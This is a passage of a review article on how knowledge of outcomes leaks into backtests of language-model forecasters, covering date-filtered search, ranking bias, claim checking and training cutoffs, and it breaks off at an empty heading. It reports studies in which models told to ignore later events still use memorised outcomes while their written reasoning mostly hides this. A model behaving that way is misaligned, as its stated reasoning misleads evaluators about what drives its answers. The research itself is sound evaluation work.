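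The rule for choosing which questions to keep can also reveal the outcome. Hindcast, the backtest with an archive of Reddit posts, started with 7,913 Polymarket markets, of which 3,427 had resolved yes or no. Ye and colleagues wanted markets that people on Reddit had discussed beforehand, because an archive with nothing on a topic can't help any model, but their check for discussion used the outcome.

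For each market, a language model (Qwen3-32B) ran five searches for each side and labelled each item it found as strong evidence, weak evidence, irrelevant, or contrary evidence. Each side's score was twice the number of strong items, plus the number of weak ones, minus the number of contrary ones. The model then compared the two sides, rated how far the posts supported the side that had won, and gave the market an overall label of strong, weak or none. Only markets labelled strong could enter the test.

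Suppose Reddit users clearly favour one side in each of 100 markets, and that side wins 70 of them. A forecaster who always picks the side Reddit users favour will be right 70% of the time. If the tester keeps only the markets where that side won, the same forecaster will be right every time, because the tester has removed the 30 markets it got wrong.

Hindcast's rule may be less strict than this. The overall label describes the quality of the evidence, and the paper doesn't specify whether a market with strong evidence for the losing side could also receive that label. The test isn't trivially easy, since even the most accurate model got only 72.8% of the questions right with access to the archive.

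Still, there is good reason to think that hindsight shaped the selection. When the models took the test without knowing the outcomes, they rated the evidence they found as strong for between 20 and 100 of the 216 markets, depending on the model. Qwen3-32B provides the most informative comparison because it had also done the original check. It rated the evidence as strong for all 216 markets when it knew the outcomes, but for only 100 on average when it didn't. It could search nearly the same posts both times, because the archive ends on 31 January 2026 and most of the markets closed after that. However, it ran different searches, so hindsight may not explain the whole drop.

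The archive helped most on markets where the models rated the evidence as strong, typically raising accuracy by about 14 percentage points. It made little difference where they found no useful evidence. A selection rule that favours markets with good evidence will therefore make search look more valuable than it is on prediction markets in general. Qwen3-32B's large gain from search would probably have been smaller on a random sample of Polymarket questions.

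The team also used the outcomes to balance the set. About 83% of the resolved markets had resolved no, but the final set has 106 yes and 110 no. Someone who always answered no would be right about 83% of the time on the original pool and 51% of the time on the test. So the test is easier for a forecaster that follows Reddit and harder for one that relies on most such events not happening. Both changes favour the models with search in the comparison that Hindcast was built to make. Ye and colleagues could avoid the first problem by having a model measure how much relevant discussion there was on either side without seeing the outcome.

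*PROPHET* raises a similar concern. Its builders kept only questions they considered "inferable", using a statistical measure of whether the answer could be worked out from the news articles supplied. But someone making a real decision doesn't know in advance which questions the news will settle, so scores on the inferable ones will overstate how well a forecaster would do in practice.

### How well do search-engine date filters work?

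Even with a fair set of questions, a forecaster that searches the live web may find the outcome there. Many testers rely on the search engine's date filter to prevent this. *AIA Forecaster* gives the example of a model asked to predict, as of July 2024, whether Alphabet's share price will reach $190 by December. A search for analysis of Google's share price might return an article that reports the outcome, even though the search was limited to articles from before the cutoff.

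El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how often this happens. They took 393 resolved questions from Metaculus tournaments and had a language model write 10 to 20 search queries for each. They ran the queries through Google and DuckDuckGo with the date filters set to the day each question opened. They collected 38,879 pages from Google and 34,454 from DuckDuckGo, which returned usable results for 389 of the questions.

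Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, then used the question, its answer and the cutoff date to score each page from 0 (nothing relevant from after the cutoff) to 4 (the page reveals the answer). About a third of the pages from each search engine contained some later information, though much of it was harmless. The table shows the share of questions with at least one page at or above each score.

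| Most serious leak found | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| On the topic, but no help with the answer | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| Weak hint | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| Major hint | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Answer revealed | 41.0% | 54.8% |

These shares depend on one language model's judgments. Two people scored 134 of the pages, and the model gave the same score 76% of the time, counting the two lowest levels as one. Most disagreements were between neighbouring levels. That is decent agreement, but a question counts as leaky if even one of its roughly 100 pages does, so rare false alarms add up. If the model wrongly gave a 4 to one page in 500, about 18% of clean questions would end up in the bottom row. A check on 134 pages is too small to rule out an error rate that low. The true shares could be somewhat lower than those in the table, although the researchers' examples leave no doubt that date filters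 let answers through.

They also tested whether the leaks affect forecasts. They took 93 yes/no questions that opened in 2025, after the training cutoff of gpt-oss-120b, and for which Google had returned at least one page revealing the answer. The model made forecasts using different groups of pages:

| Pages given to the model | Average number of pages | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.244 |
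| No relevant later information | 73.5 | 0.242 |
| Weak hints or worse | 9.6 | 0.128 |
| Major hints or worse | 4.8 | 0.108 |
| Answer revealed | 2.6 | 0.129 |

With clean pages, the model scored 0.242 (lower is better), barely better than answering 50% to every question. With pages that contained major hints or the answer, it scored 0.108. (The abstract gives these scores as 0.24 and 0.10.) It did slightly worse with only the pages that revealed the answer. El Lahib and colleagues think the pages with major hints helped by confirming what the others said. The prompt may also have contributed, because it included a statement that the conditions for a yes had not yet been met, which would give the model a reason to distrust a page reporting that they had.

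This experiment shows what happens when a leak exists and the model reads it. It doesn't estimate how much a typical backtest overstates a forecaster's skill, because every question had a page that revealed the answer and the leaky groups contained no ordinary pages. A real agent might open 20 of the 100 pages. If it chose them at random and two or three of the 100 gave away the answer, it would open at least one of those between a third and a half of the time. Agents don't choose at random, though, and a page with the answer is likely to look relevant.

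The 0.108 figure should also be treated with caution because the model that sorted the pages had access to the answers. It could have mistakenly put old pages in a leaky group because they happened to point to the right answer. The forecaster was the same model and would tend to read those pages the same way. The researchers acknowledge the risk of shared misreadings and recommend using a different model to sort the pages in future.

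### How later information gets past the filter

The simplest way search results give away the outcome is that publishers edit pages after posting them. For a question about whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, with a search cutoff in November 2021, Google returned a database of missile launches. Its publisher first posted it in 2017 and kept adding launches through 2023. The date filter apparently used the original posting date.

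A web page can reveal the outcome even when the article on it was written before the cutoff. For the same missile question, the search turned up a 2016 article that contained nothing from after the cutoff, but a list of related articles next to it included one reporting a launch in December 2023. Comments and advertisements can also reveal later information, so a tester who checked only the body of the article would wrongly think the page was safe.

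The dates on web pages can also be wrong. El Lahib and colleagues found a page marked as last updated in 2020 that mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. This gave away the answer to a question about whether NATO would admit another member before 2024. Paleka and colleagues found an article dated January 2024 that mentioned the Nobel Peace Prize announced that October. So testers can't solve the problem just by discarding pages whose stated dates are too late.

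A page can even give away the answer by leaving something out. One question with an October 2021 cutoff asked whether the United States and Iran would go to war by 2024. The search returned a CNN timeline of conflict between the two countries from 1951 to 2025, which listed no such war. The date filter failed to exclude the page even though its web address contained the date June 2025.

Financial data can also include information from after the forecast date. Enron restated several years of earnings, and as Paleka and colleagues note, many databases no longer show the original figures. A model that uses one of these databases to look up what investors knew at the time gets figures they had never seen. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) recommends using records that preserve what was available on each date, because later editing and selection can otherwise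 make a model appear to have found a profitable strategy.

Choosing more recent questions reduces leaks because publishers have had less time to update their pages, but it doesn't eliminate them. In the audit, 46% to 48% of the pages for questions from 2021 and 2022 contained information from after the cutoff, compared with 27% to 28% for questions from 2025.

### Search rankings shaped by later events

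Even if a tester removed every page containing later information, the order of the remaining pages could still reveal something about later events, because today's search engine selects and ranks them. When Paleka and colleagues searched Google for "jan 6" with results limited to before 2020, one of the top results was about how the Electoral College works. Before the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, few people searching for that date would have wanted an article on the Electoral College. A model given this result while forecasting from 2019 would have a hint that something political would happen on that day.

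Similar patterns appeared in other searches. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 prominently returned results about the city's Institute of Virology. A search for "October 7" limited to before 2022 returned articles about conflict in the Middle East, while "June 18" returned ordinary results about the date, with no mention of the Battle of Waterloo. A search for "Yamal" limited to the first half of 2022 returned a fan forum's discussion of a 14-year-old Barcelona footballer among the top five results.

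These examples are hand-picked, and the researchers say they can only hypothesise about the cause in many of them. The Institute of Virology might have ranked highly in 2018 too, and nobody can rerun Google as it was then to check. But the mechanism is plausible, because people link to and click on old pages that have become important, and the language models inside search engines learn associations from text written after the event.

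A frozen corpus doesn't solve this if a current search engine still ranks its pages. Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) let agents in *OWE-Bench*, a benchmark of engineering tasks, search a web snapshot dated 1 October 2026, and acknowledge that the snapshot doesn't control for search rankings. Paleka and colleagues suggest two remedies. The tester can rank pages with a simple formula that counts matching words and gives rare words more weight, since the formula contains no knowledge of events, or with a language model from before the as-of date. Either would probably make the search worse, so the test would understate what a forecaster could do with a good search engine. Hindcast mostly follows the second suggestion, as it ranks posts with a model from 2025 and most of its as-of dates are at the end of January 2026.

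### Filtering by a second model

Many testers who use live search have a second language model screen the results, as Ma and colleagues did. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) combines this screening with other protections. The system first applies the search engine's date filter, because otherwise the second model would have to discard most of the results. The second model then judges each result by its content, ignoring its stated date. The system also limits the dates that its other tools can use and blocks websites that will report the outcome. The researchers left the forecasting models' built-in web search off because it would have bypassed these protections.

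*AIA Forecaster* reports how well such a model works. Its team checked 502 sets of search results by hand and found leaks in 25. The second model had caught 16 of these and missed 9. It had also flagged 65 clean sets, so only about one flag in five was correct. The team describes it as a detector designed to miss little, but it missed more than a third of the sets with leaks. Only about 2% of the sets it passed contained a leak, mainly because leaks were rare.

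The team then tested whether leaks had affected its forecaster's score. Removing every flagged response changed the Brier score from 0.1159 to 0.1161. In a harsher test, the team replaced the forecast with 0.5 on every question that had five or more flags, which gave a score of 0.1166. These results suggest that the leaks the second model detected had little effect on the score. They are less informative about the leaks it missed, because those remain in the results in both tests.

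The AIA team estimates that about 1.65% of all its search results contained a leak, while El Lahib and colleagues found later information in a third of pages. The two figures measure different things. The AIA team used a model to check search snippets and the passages that the forecaster cited for evidence of knowledge from after the cutoff. El Lahib and colleagues checked the text of whole pages, or selected passages of long ones, and counted any later information, even if it was irrelevant to the question. The two teams also used different search services.

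Testers disagree about how much information the second model should have. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance* recommends giving it the same date limit as the forecaster, so that information about later events can't influence which evidence it keeps.

 

The drawback is that a model whose knowledge ends in 2021 may not realise that an undated reference to Finland as a NATO member comes from a later date, while a model with current knowledge would spot this at once. An audit aims to find as many leaks as possible, so it makes sense to use a well-informed model. For filtering the evidence that a forecaster will see, Ma and colleagues' approach of hiding both the question and the answer from the second model is safer, even if more leaks get through.

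Filtering can also bias the test even when it removes every article that reveals the outcome. Suppose an article from June says a strike is almost certain, and in December the publisher adds a note that the union called it off. The filter correctly removes the article, but a person forecasting in June would have read the original version and might well have been misled. Paleka and colleagues point out that removing such articles spares the AI forecaster some of the misleading evidence people faced at the time, so its score will be too good even though it never saw the outcome. To avoid this, the tester needs the article as it stood in June.

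## Can a model be kept from using outcomes it saw in training?

Even without a search tool, a forecaster may have learned a past event's outcome from its training data. Using only questions from after the training cutoff avoids this if the stated cutoff is correct, but it rules out nearly all past events. Researchers have tried to make older questions usable by telling models to ignore what they learned about later events, hiding names and dates, checking a model's reasoning for facts from after the forecast date, and training new models only on old text.

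### How reliable is a stated cutoff?

Developers publish a cutoff to tell users when a model's answers may be out of date, not, as Paleka and colleagues point out, to help anyone separate training data from test questions. The cutoff may cover only pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns from a huge body of text. Developers then tune the model using people's judgments of its answers, and judgments collected after the cutoff can bring in newer information. The system prompt, the instructions that the developer places before every conversation, can contain even newer information. In Anthropic's chat app, the system prompt for a Claude model with a November 2024 cutoff reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025. Some developers, such as Mistral, publish no cutoff at all.

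The August 2024 version of GPT-4o has a stated cutoff of October 2023. When Paleka and colleagues asked it when President Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, it replied that it had no record of a specific meeting. When they told it in the system prompt that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date and city, 15 November in San Francisco. The two governments did not announce the meeting until 8 November. The answer looks like knowledge from after the cutoff, but they say in a footnote that they can't confirm this. In October the press was already discussing a November visit by Xi, so the model could have guessed the date.

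A model's knowledge can also end at different dates for different sources. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) estimated these dates, called effective cutoffs, by testing models on successive versions of the same source. The effective cutoffs often differed drastically from the reported cutoffs, and they varied between sources within one model's training data.

*LLMLagBench* (2025) reports three conflicting cutoff dates for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. OpenAI's stated cutoff is mid-2024, the model's answers became unreliable for events after September 2023, and its answer when asked for its cutoff was September 2021. So asking a model is not a good way to find its cutoff.

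Measuring the cutoff doesn't solve the problem either. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) compared two methods on 13 models. The average error was about ten months for estimates based on the verb tenses a model associates with each year, and 2.7 years for those based on how well it predicts dated text. More importantly, these methods estimate when most of a model's knowledge ends, but a single later document can spoil a backtest.

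To be safe, Paleka and colleagues suggest either leaving a buffer of a few months after the model's stated cutoff or using only questions that resolve after its release. A model's parameters can't contain anything from after its release, and most providers give a model a new version name if they change its parameters, though a developer can still update the system prompt. Both options reduce the number of usable questions, which are already scarce.

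Forecast-Dojo uses the stated cutoff for models that have one and the release date for most of the others. Its test period starts on 1 March 2026, only 13 days after GPT-5.6 Sol's stated cutoff of 16 February. A leak would have made that model look better, but it still did worse than the market.

### Telling the model to ignore what it knows

The easiest way to use older questions is to tell the model to use only what was known before a certain date. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on nine models with 477 yes/no questions from Metaculus tournaments. Of these, 201 had resolved before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs, so every model could have seen the answers. The other 276 resolved after the latest cutoff, so no model could have. The models answered with and without an instruction to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023, and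 with and without step-by-step reasoning. If the instruction worked and the two sets were equally hard, the models would do about equally well on both.

The models did much better on the old questions, with an average Brier score of about 0.11 compared with 0.24 on the new ones. The instruction closed 48% of this gap. The "52% performance gap" in the paper's abstract is the share that remained, not a 52% difference in Brier scores.

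The paper gives inconsistent figures for the remaining gap in Brier points. With the instruction and no step-by-step reasoning, the gap was 0.086 for the three reasoning models and 0.064 for the other six, an average of about 0.07. That is consistent with the instruction having closed about half of a 0.13 gap. But the caption of the paper's first figure gives scores of 0.13 for old questions with the instruction and 0.26 for new ones. That leaves a gap of 0.13, which would mean the instruction had closed very little of it. Even a gap of 0.07 is more than twice the difference between Halawi and colleagues' 2024 system and the human crowd.

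The instruction closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, where a gap of 0.111 remained. Li and colleagues suggest that models learn widely reported events, such as elections, more deeply. If so, the instruction works least well on the kinds of questions that forecasting tests often include.

The new questions might have been harder, so the researchers checked this in three ways. Metaculus forecasters, judged on their predictions from each question's first two weeks, scored nearly the same on the old questions (0.232) as on the new ones (0.243). Each model's score also got worse at its own cutoff, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 in September 2024 and about 0.17 for DeepSeek-V3.2 around January 2025. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, which fell between those two cutoffs, DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, although the two did about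 equally well on questions that neither could have seen. Any one of these results could have another explanation, but together they make it hard to attribute the gap to difficulty.

A tester can't rely on a model's written reasoning to show that it isn't using what it remembers. An automated audit found no reference to later events in more than 98% of the reasoning the models wrote under the instruction, yet the gap remained. Some violations were obvious, as when Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a 100% probability that a new country would join NATO in 2023 and cited ratifications by Turkey and Hungary that took place after the date it was supposed to be forecasting from.

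Step-by-step reasoning didn't help either once the instruction was in place. The gap grew slightly, from 0.086 to 0.097 for the reasoning models and from 0.064 to 0.067 for the others. Li and colleagues think that training reasoning models to produce both correct answers and reasoning that follows instructions teaches them to justify answers they have already memorized. They didn't test this, and the three reasoning models may just have memorized more.

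People have the same difficulty. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave participants descriptions of unfamiliar events and told some of them how the events had ended. Those who knew the outcome judged it more likely than those who didn't, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know, and they were largely unaware of the effect. Researchers can avoid this problem by finding participants who haven't heard how an event ended. The equivalent for language models is to use one whose training cutoff is earlier than the outcome.

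### Hiding names and dates

A model can't easily recall what happened to a company if it doesn't know which company the question is about. Glasserman and Lin tested this idea in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (2023), using GPT-3.5, whose training data ended in September 2021. They showed it news headlines and asked whether each was good or bad for the company's share price in the short term. They then simulated buying the shares after good news and betting against them after bad news, holding each position for about a day.

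To hide a company's identity, the researchers replaced its name and the names of its products with "Blahblahblah", since a headline about a new iPhone would identify Apple. They used one set of headlines collected from the web and another from Thomson Reuters about companies in the S&P 500. If GPT-3.5 had been using its memory of what happened next, hiding the names should have lowered its returns during the training period. The table shows average daily returns in hundredths of a percent.

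| Headlines and period | Names shown | Names hidden | p-value of difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web, 2015 to September 2021 | 25.1 | 31.0 | 0.066 |
| Thomson Reuters, 2015 to September 2021 | 10.7 | 13.8 | 0.017 |
| Web, October 2021 to 2022 | 16.3 | 11.1 | 0.23 |
| Thomson Reuters, October 2021 to 2022 | 6.1 | 12.2 | 0.064 |

In the training period, returns went up when the company names were hidden. Glasserman and Lin conclude that the model's general knowledge of the companies hurt it more than any memory of the outcomes helped, which they call the distraction effect. Memory of later events can also lower a backtest score as well as raise it. When Pfizer agreed to buy Allergan for $160 billion, GPT-3.5 rated the news bad for Allergan with the name shown and good with it hidden. Allergan's shares rose 6% immediately, then dropped 15% when the deal fell through six months later. Memory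 of the collapse may have led the model to misjudge the immediate reaction.

The result depends on how you measure success. On the web headlines, GPT-3.5 was wrong about 18% of the time with the names shown and 39% with them hidden, so an accuracy test might have favoured showing them, but its mistakes with the names shown could be much more expensive. A model is also unlikely to have memorised a single day's share price movement after a minor headline, so the result may not apply to elections or wars, whose outcomes it is much more likely to remember.

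Newer models are also better at working out hidden details. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) gave GPT-4o the opening statements from company earnings calls, with names, numbers, places and dates removed. From one statement about delayed shipments, a large order and retail design centres, it identified the furniture company Ethan Allen and the first quarter of 2018. It identified every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and gave the right quarter and year for 93% of Apple's.

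Hiding dates from a model works no better, because the model can often work them out. Given a day's front-page headlines from *The Wall Street Journal* without the date, GPT-4o named the right month and year 90% of the time for days before its training cutoff, but only 21% of the time for later days.

Even if a model can't identify the company in a disguised question, it might still recognise the period or the industry and remember what happened. Removing more detail makes the question less useful. To forecast whether two countries will agree to a ceasefire by January, a forecaster needs to know which countries they are and search for news about them. If a tester hides the names, the score measures how well the model handles disguised questions, which may be a poor guide to how well it handles real ones.

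### Checking each claim for its date

Another approach lets the model see the original question but checks everything it writes. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, built a system called TimeSPEC that works as follows:

1. A language model searches for material from before the as-of date and writes a draft forecast with its reasons.
2. A checker splits the reasons into individual claims and finds out when each became public, using web searches where necessary. It rejects claims from after the as-of date.
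3. If it rejects any, the model searches again with different queries and writes a new draft, which the checker also examines.
4. A final step makes a forecast from the question and the claims that passed.

Suppose the system has to rank airline shares as of 1 December 2019. The checker would accept a claim that one airline had reported falling profits in October, and reject a claim that travel restrictions would ground its planes in March 2020.

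To measure how much the leaked claims matter, the researchers estimate how much each claim changes the forecast, averaged over many combinations of the other claims. This average is called the claim's Shapley value. The leakage rate is the share of the total influence that comes from leaked claims. If three claims account for 50%, 30% and 20% of the influence and only the second is leaked, the rate is 30%.

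TimeSPEC was tested on three tasks using the model Qwen3.5-35B. The first was to rank five shares from the same industry by their returns from December 2019 to June 2020, when the pandemic hit the markets. The others were to predict the salaries in 137 basketball contracts and the results of 100 US Supreme Court cases. The table compares TimeSPEC with a model that had only an instruction about the date, and with one that also had date-filtered search but no checker. Higher scores are better, and leakage rates are in brackets. Each task is scored differently, so scores are comparable only within a column.

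| Method | Share ranking | NBA salaries | Supreme Court cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date instruction only | 0.704 (26.0%) | 0.635 (58.5%) | 0.815 (11.7%) |
| Date-filtered search | 0.724 (73.3%) | 0.889 (61.7%) | 0.835 (32.5%) |
| TimeSPEC | 0.613 (12.2%) | 0.695 (12.8%) | 0.818 (5.9%) |

TimeSPEC was less accurate than the date instruction alone on shares, more accurate on salaries, where it could find evidence such as the contracts of similar players, and about as accurate on court cases. Its accuracy was lower than that of unchecked search by 0.111 on shares, 0.194 on salaries and 0.017 on court cases. Zhang and colleagues take these differences to measure how much of the apparent skill came from leaks. Their figures show the largest difference on salaries, although they say it was on shares.

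That reading is plausible for shares. A random ranking scores 0.5, and 0.704 means a correlation of about 0.41 between the predicted and actual rankings. It's hard to believe that anyone in December 2019 could have ranked shares that well for a period dominated by a pandemic nobody knew was coming. But TimeSPEC's 0.613 may not be what the model would score without leakage, because its leakage rate was still 12.2% and the checker may have rejected some valid evidence.

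The bigger problem is that TimeSPEC checks only what the model writes. Li and colleagues found that a model can benefit from remembering the outcome even when its written reasoning shows no sign of it. The final forecast also comes from a language model, whose memory can influence how much weight it gives to the claims that passed. For instance, given ten true claims from before the as-of date, five pointing each way, it might favour the five that point to the actual outcome. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method blocks leaked knowledge without removing it.

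In a larger test by the same researchers, Qwen3.5-35B reviewed its own claims on 1,942 Autocast questions, all of which had resolved before the models' cutoffs. This cut its leakage rate from 5.2% to 1.6%, but its Brier score barely changed, from 0.195 to 0.201. The leaked claims may not have helped it much, or it may have kept using the same knowledge without writing it down, which is hard to rule out.

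### Can the missing forecast be recovered?

Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that no instruction can solve this problem, because the tester wants to know how a different model would have answered, one trained in the same way but only on text from before the as-of date. The tester has only a model that also trained on the outcome.

Suppose a tester tells a model to ignore everything after early 2007 and asks whether the US will be in recession in 2008. If the model answers yes, it may be recalling the outcome, or it may be making the same forecast that a model trained only on data up to early 2007 would have made. If it answers no, it may be making a forecasting error, or it may be imitating the optimistic forecasts economists made in 2007. In both cases, the tester can't tell what the earlier model would have answered. Trying more prompts doesn't help, because every answer still comes from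 a model whose training data included the outcome.

The same argument applies to further training intended to make a model forget an outcome. A tester can't tell from the model's answers alone whether the training removed the outcome or only stopped the model from revealing it. The tester would need to examine what had changed inside the model.

A memory test also can't prove that a model doesn't know an outcome. If the model recalls the outcome, we know it has the information, but if it doesn't, a different prompt might still bring the information out. In tests by Lopez-Lira and colleagues, GPT-4o correctly recalled whether Apple's share price had risen or fallen in a given month 73% of the time without hints, and 84% of the time when given the prices from the previous two months.

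They also tested the instruction by telling GPT-4o to ignore anything after 2010 and asking, for each quarter, whether US economic growth would exceed 2.5%. It was right 97.6% of the time before 2010 and 98.0% afterwards. For quarters after its real training cutoff, it was right only 40% of the time, though there were just six of them. It's hard to see how the model could have reached 98.0% if it had really ignored everything after 2010.

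Some researchers use old questions for their main test and add a few new ones as a check. Lopez-Lira and colleagues show that this check is unreliable with few new questions. Suppose a model is right on 80% of old questions because it remembers some of the answers, but its real accuracy is 60%. With 20 new questions, the standard error of its accuracy is about 11 percentage points, so the check could easily miss even this 20-point gap. With enough new questions to detect the gap, the tester might as well use them for the main test.

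This argument is right about individual forecasts, but with some further assumptions, testers can estimate the average effect of leakage on a score. Li and colleagues did this by assuming that their old and new questions were equally hard, and they had human forecasts to support that assumption. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) also aims to diagnose the effect of leakage rather than remove it.

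A model may also remember an outcome without using it. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) found that larger open models could recall economic outcomes when given a date, but this ability did not detectably improve their estimates of US economic growth. The test covered only 50 quarters, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

*Large Language Models* (2024), a paper on using these models in economics, is more optimistic and argues that economists can manage leakage by choosing their model and research design carefully. Its practical advice is similar to that of Lopez-Lira and colleagues, who also recommend choosing a suitable model or period, either by testing on events after the cutoff or by using a model trained only on text from before a given date.

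### Training models only on older text

If a model is trained only on text from before a given date, a tester can in principle use any later event as a question. Several teams have built such models. According to *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces a similar set of models for Polish, Drinkall and colleagues trained twelve small English models in 2024, with cutoffs from 2011 to 2022. They used news articles and old versions of Wikipedia pages, and each model was the size of the smallest GPT-2 from 2019. In 2025, He and colleagues released a series with yearly cutoffs from 1999 to 2024.

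*DatedGPT* (2026) describes twelve models with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, each with 1.3 billion parameters and trained on about 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The researchers also built a separate set of instruction-following examples for each year, so that this later training wouldn't add newer information. The models did about as well as other open models of similar size. Tests of how well they predict text from different years confirmed that their knowledge stopped at their cutoffs. When the researchers used the models to trade on news headlines, the trades had a Sharpe ratio (average return above the risk-free rate, divided by its volatility) of 3.20. That is very high, so small models can evidently get useful information from headlines, but predicting a share price from a headline is a much narrower task than forecasting a war or an election.

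Training on old text doesn't guarantee that a model hasn't seen later information, because documents can be misdated and digitised books can contain modern additions. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) cites a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 that sometimes writes "Digitized by Google". It also reports that a model built by Levine and colleagues had information about the US president in 1936, despite its 1930 cutoff. Even for the models with recent yearly cutoffs, *Reading or Remembering?* couldn't determine whether they had learned any outcomes from after their cutoffs.

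The main limitation is size. The largest models in the yearly series have about 4 billion parameters, and TypewriterLM, a model trained on English text from before 1913, has 7.24 billion. These models are far less capable than current frontier models. A tester can use them to study how forecasting works without knowledge of the outcome, but their scores don't show how well a frontier model would have done on the same questions. To find that out, a developer would have to train a frontier-size model from scratch on text from before the as-of date, and repeat this for every new date. Much less text is available for earlier dates, so the new model might still forecast less well than the one it was meant to represent.

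## How much does leakage inflate a score, and can it be measured?

A tester who can't stop a model from using what it remembers might still be able to estimate how much the memory improved its score, and correct for it. Zhang and Stadie (2026) try to do this in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*. Both also worked on TimeSPEC, the system that checks a model's claims for their dates. They define inflation as the Brier score the model would have got from legitimate knowledge alone, minus the lower (better) score it actually got. They prove that inflation can't be calculated from a backtest's scores alone, and argue that one suitable outside comparison is enough to measure it. The proof is solid, but so far the outside comparisons have given only rough estimates.

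### Comparing scores before and after the cutoff

The usual way to look for leakage is to compare a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff. If it does much better on the older ones, it may have memorised the outcomes. An early example is *LiveCodeBench* (2024), a test made of dated problems from programming contests. One DeepSeek model did much worse on problems released after August 2023, and GPT-4o did worse on problems released after its official cutoff in November. The drops were mainly on problems from one contest site, LeetCode. Forecasting researchers use the same check. *WorldReasoner* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, treats the drop after the cutoff as a sign that a model's apparent skill may partly be memorised knowledge.

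The check makes more sense for code than for forecasting, because forecasters often need recent news and programmers solving contest problems don't. A model's training data will cover the candidates and recent polls for an election one month after its cutoff, but may not show who is running in an election a year after it. Without search, the model's forecasts will therefore get worse for questions further past the cutoff, even if its training data contains none of the outcomes. The advantage on questions close to the cutoff, called recency, is legitimate because a person forecasting at the time would have had the same information.

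*Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024), which introduced the Daily Oracle questions, found this kind of decline. For several models, accuracy fell gradually in the months before their cutoffs, probably because their training data contained less about recent events, and for several it fell faster in the months after. Accuracy still declined over time when models had news articles to read.

Zhang and Stadie tested whether the usual check would flag models that couldn't have seen the answers. They used five leading models and market questions from the archive of ForecastBench, the live benchmark. For each model, they kept only questions that resolved at least 30 days after its stated cutoff, which left 332 to 767 per model. They split each model's questions at the median resolution date and compared the older half with the newer half. To adjust for difficulty, they scored each forecast by how much lower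 its squared error was than the crowd's.

GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 all did significantly better on the older half, by 0.044 to 0.061. A tester who mistook the midpoint for the cutoff would have found leakage in all four. The fifth model, MiniMax-M3, had a gap of only 0.017, which wasn't significant, but it had the latest cutoff and so the shortest period to test. When all five models were tested only on questions that resolved from 2 March 2026 onwards, every gap shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017. So the size of the gap depended mostly on how much time the questions covered.

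This result depends on the stated cutoffs being right. Zhang and Stadie argue that the shrinking gaps support those cutoffs, but I don't think they do. If GPT-5's training data actually ran to March 2025 rather than September 2024, leakage could have helped it on the oldest questions in its full set, and the gap would still vanish among questions from March 2026. The experiment also doesn't prove that recency caused the gaps, since the mix of questions or the quality of the crowd forecasts may have changed over the same months. But either change would also mislead a tester who relied on the check.

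### Why the scores alone can't settle it

Suppose a model's Brier score is 0.15 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.20 on later ones. Memorised outcomes may have improved the first score by 0.05, and without them the model would have scored 0.20 on both sets. Or the model may have scored 0.15 without using memorised outcomes, because it knew more about the earlier period. Both explanations fit exactly the same forecasts and outcomes, so no analysis of the scores can show which is right.

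Zhang and Stadie's theorem generalises this example:

1. A model can't have memorised outcomes from after its cutoff, so its score on those questions is its honest score.
2. On older questions, the observed score is the honest score minus the inflation, and the tester sees only the result of the subtraction.
3. The later questions don't fix the honest score on the older ones, because recency may have changed it by any amount.
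4. The honest score on the older questions could therefore be anything from the observed score up to 1, the worst possible Brier score.

In the example, leakage could be inflating the score by anything from 0 to 0.85. With more questions, the tester could estimate the 0.15 more precisely, but the range would stay just as wide.

The top of that range is unrealistic, since a model would have to be certain and wrong on every question to score 1. A tester could reasonably assume that the score without leakage would be no worse than 0.25, which anyone can get by always answering 50%. This narrows the possible inflation to between 0 and 0.10. But the scores are still as consistent with no leakage as with an inflation of 0.10, which is more than three times the gap between Halawi and colleagues' system and the human crowd.

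A test can be affected by leakage even when a model scores the same on questions from before and after its training cutoff. If the older questions were harder, a model might score 0.25 on them without leakage and 0.20 on the newer ones, and leakage that improved the older score by 0.05 would make the two equal. *Test of Time* (2025) shows that rewording questions can also remove a clear drop in performance after the cutoff. It used a language model, o4-mini, to reword 400 LiveCodeBench problems without changing their solutions. GPT-4 and GPT-4o performed clearly worse after their cutoffs on the original problems, but not on the reworded ones. Rewording may have reduced the inflation itself by making it harder for the models to use what they had memorised. Even so, when a language model wrote the questions in a forecasting test, similar scores before and after the cutoff are weak evidence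 about whether the tested model saw the outcomes.

The theorem also changes how we should read the estimate by Li and colleagues. They found that models scored about 0.13 better on questions the models could have seen than on newer ones, and that human forecasters found the two sets about equally hard. But the humans had up-to-date news for both sets and the models didn't, so we can't tell from the human scores how much of the 0.13 came from recency.

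Lopez-Lira and colleagues had already argued that we can't recover what a model would have forecast without the outcome in its training data. Zhang and Stadie's result is about average scores. It still allows a tester to estimate the inflation, but only with information from outside the backtest that limits what the score could have been without leakage.

### How much partial memory is worth

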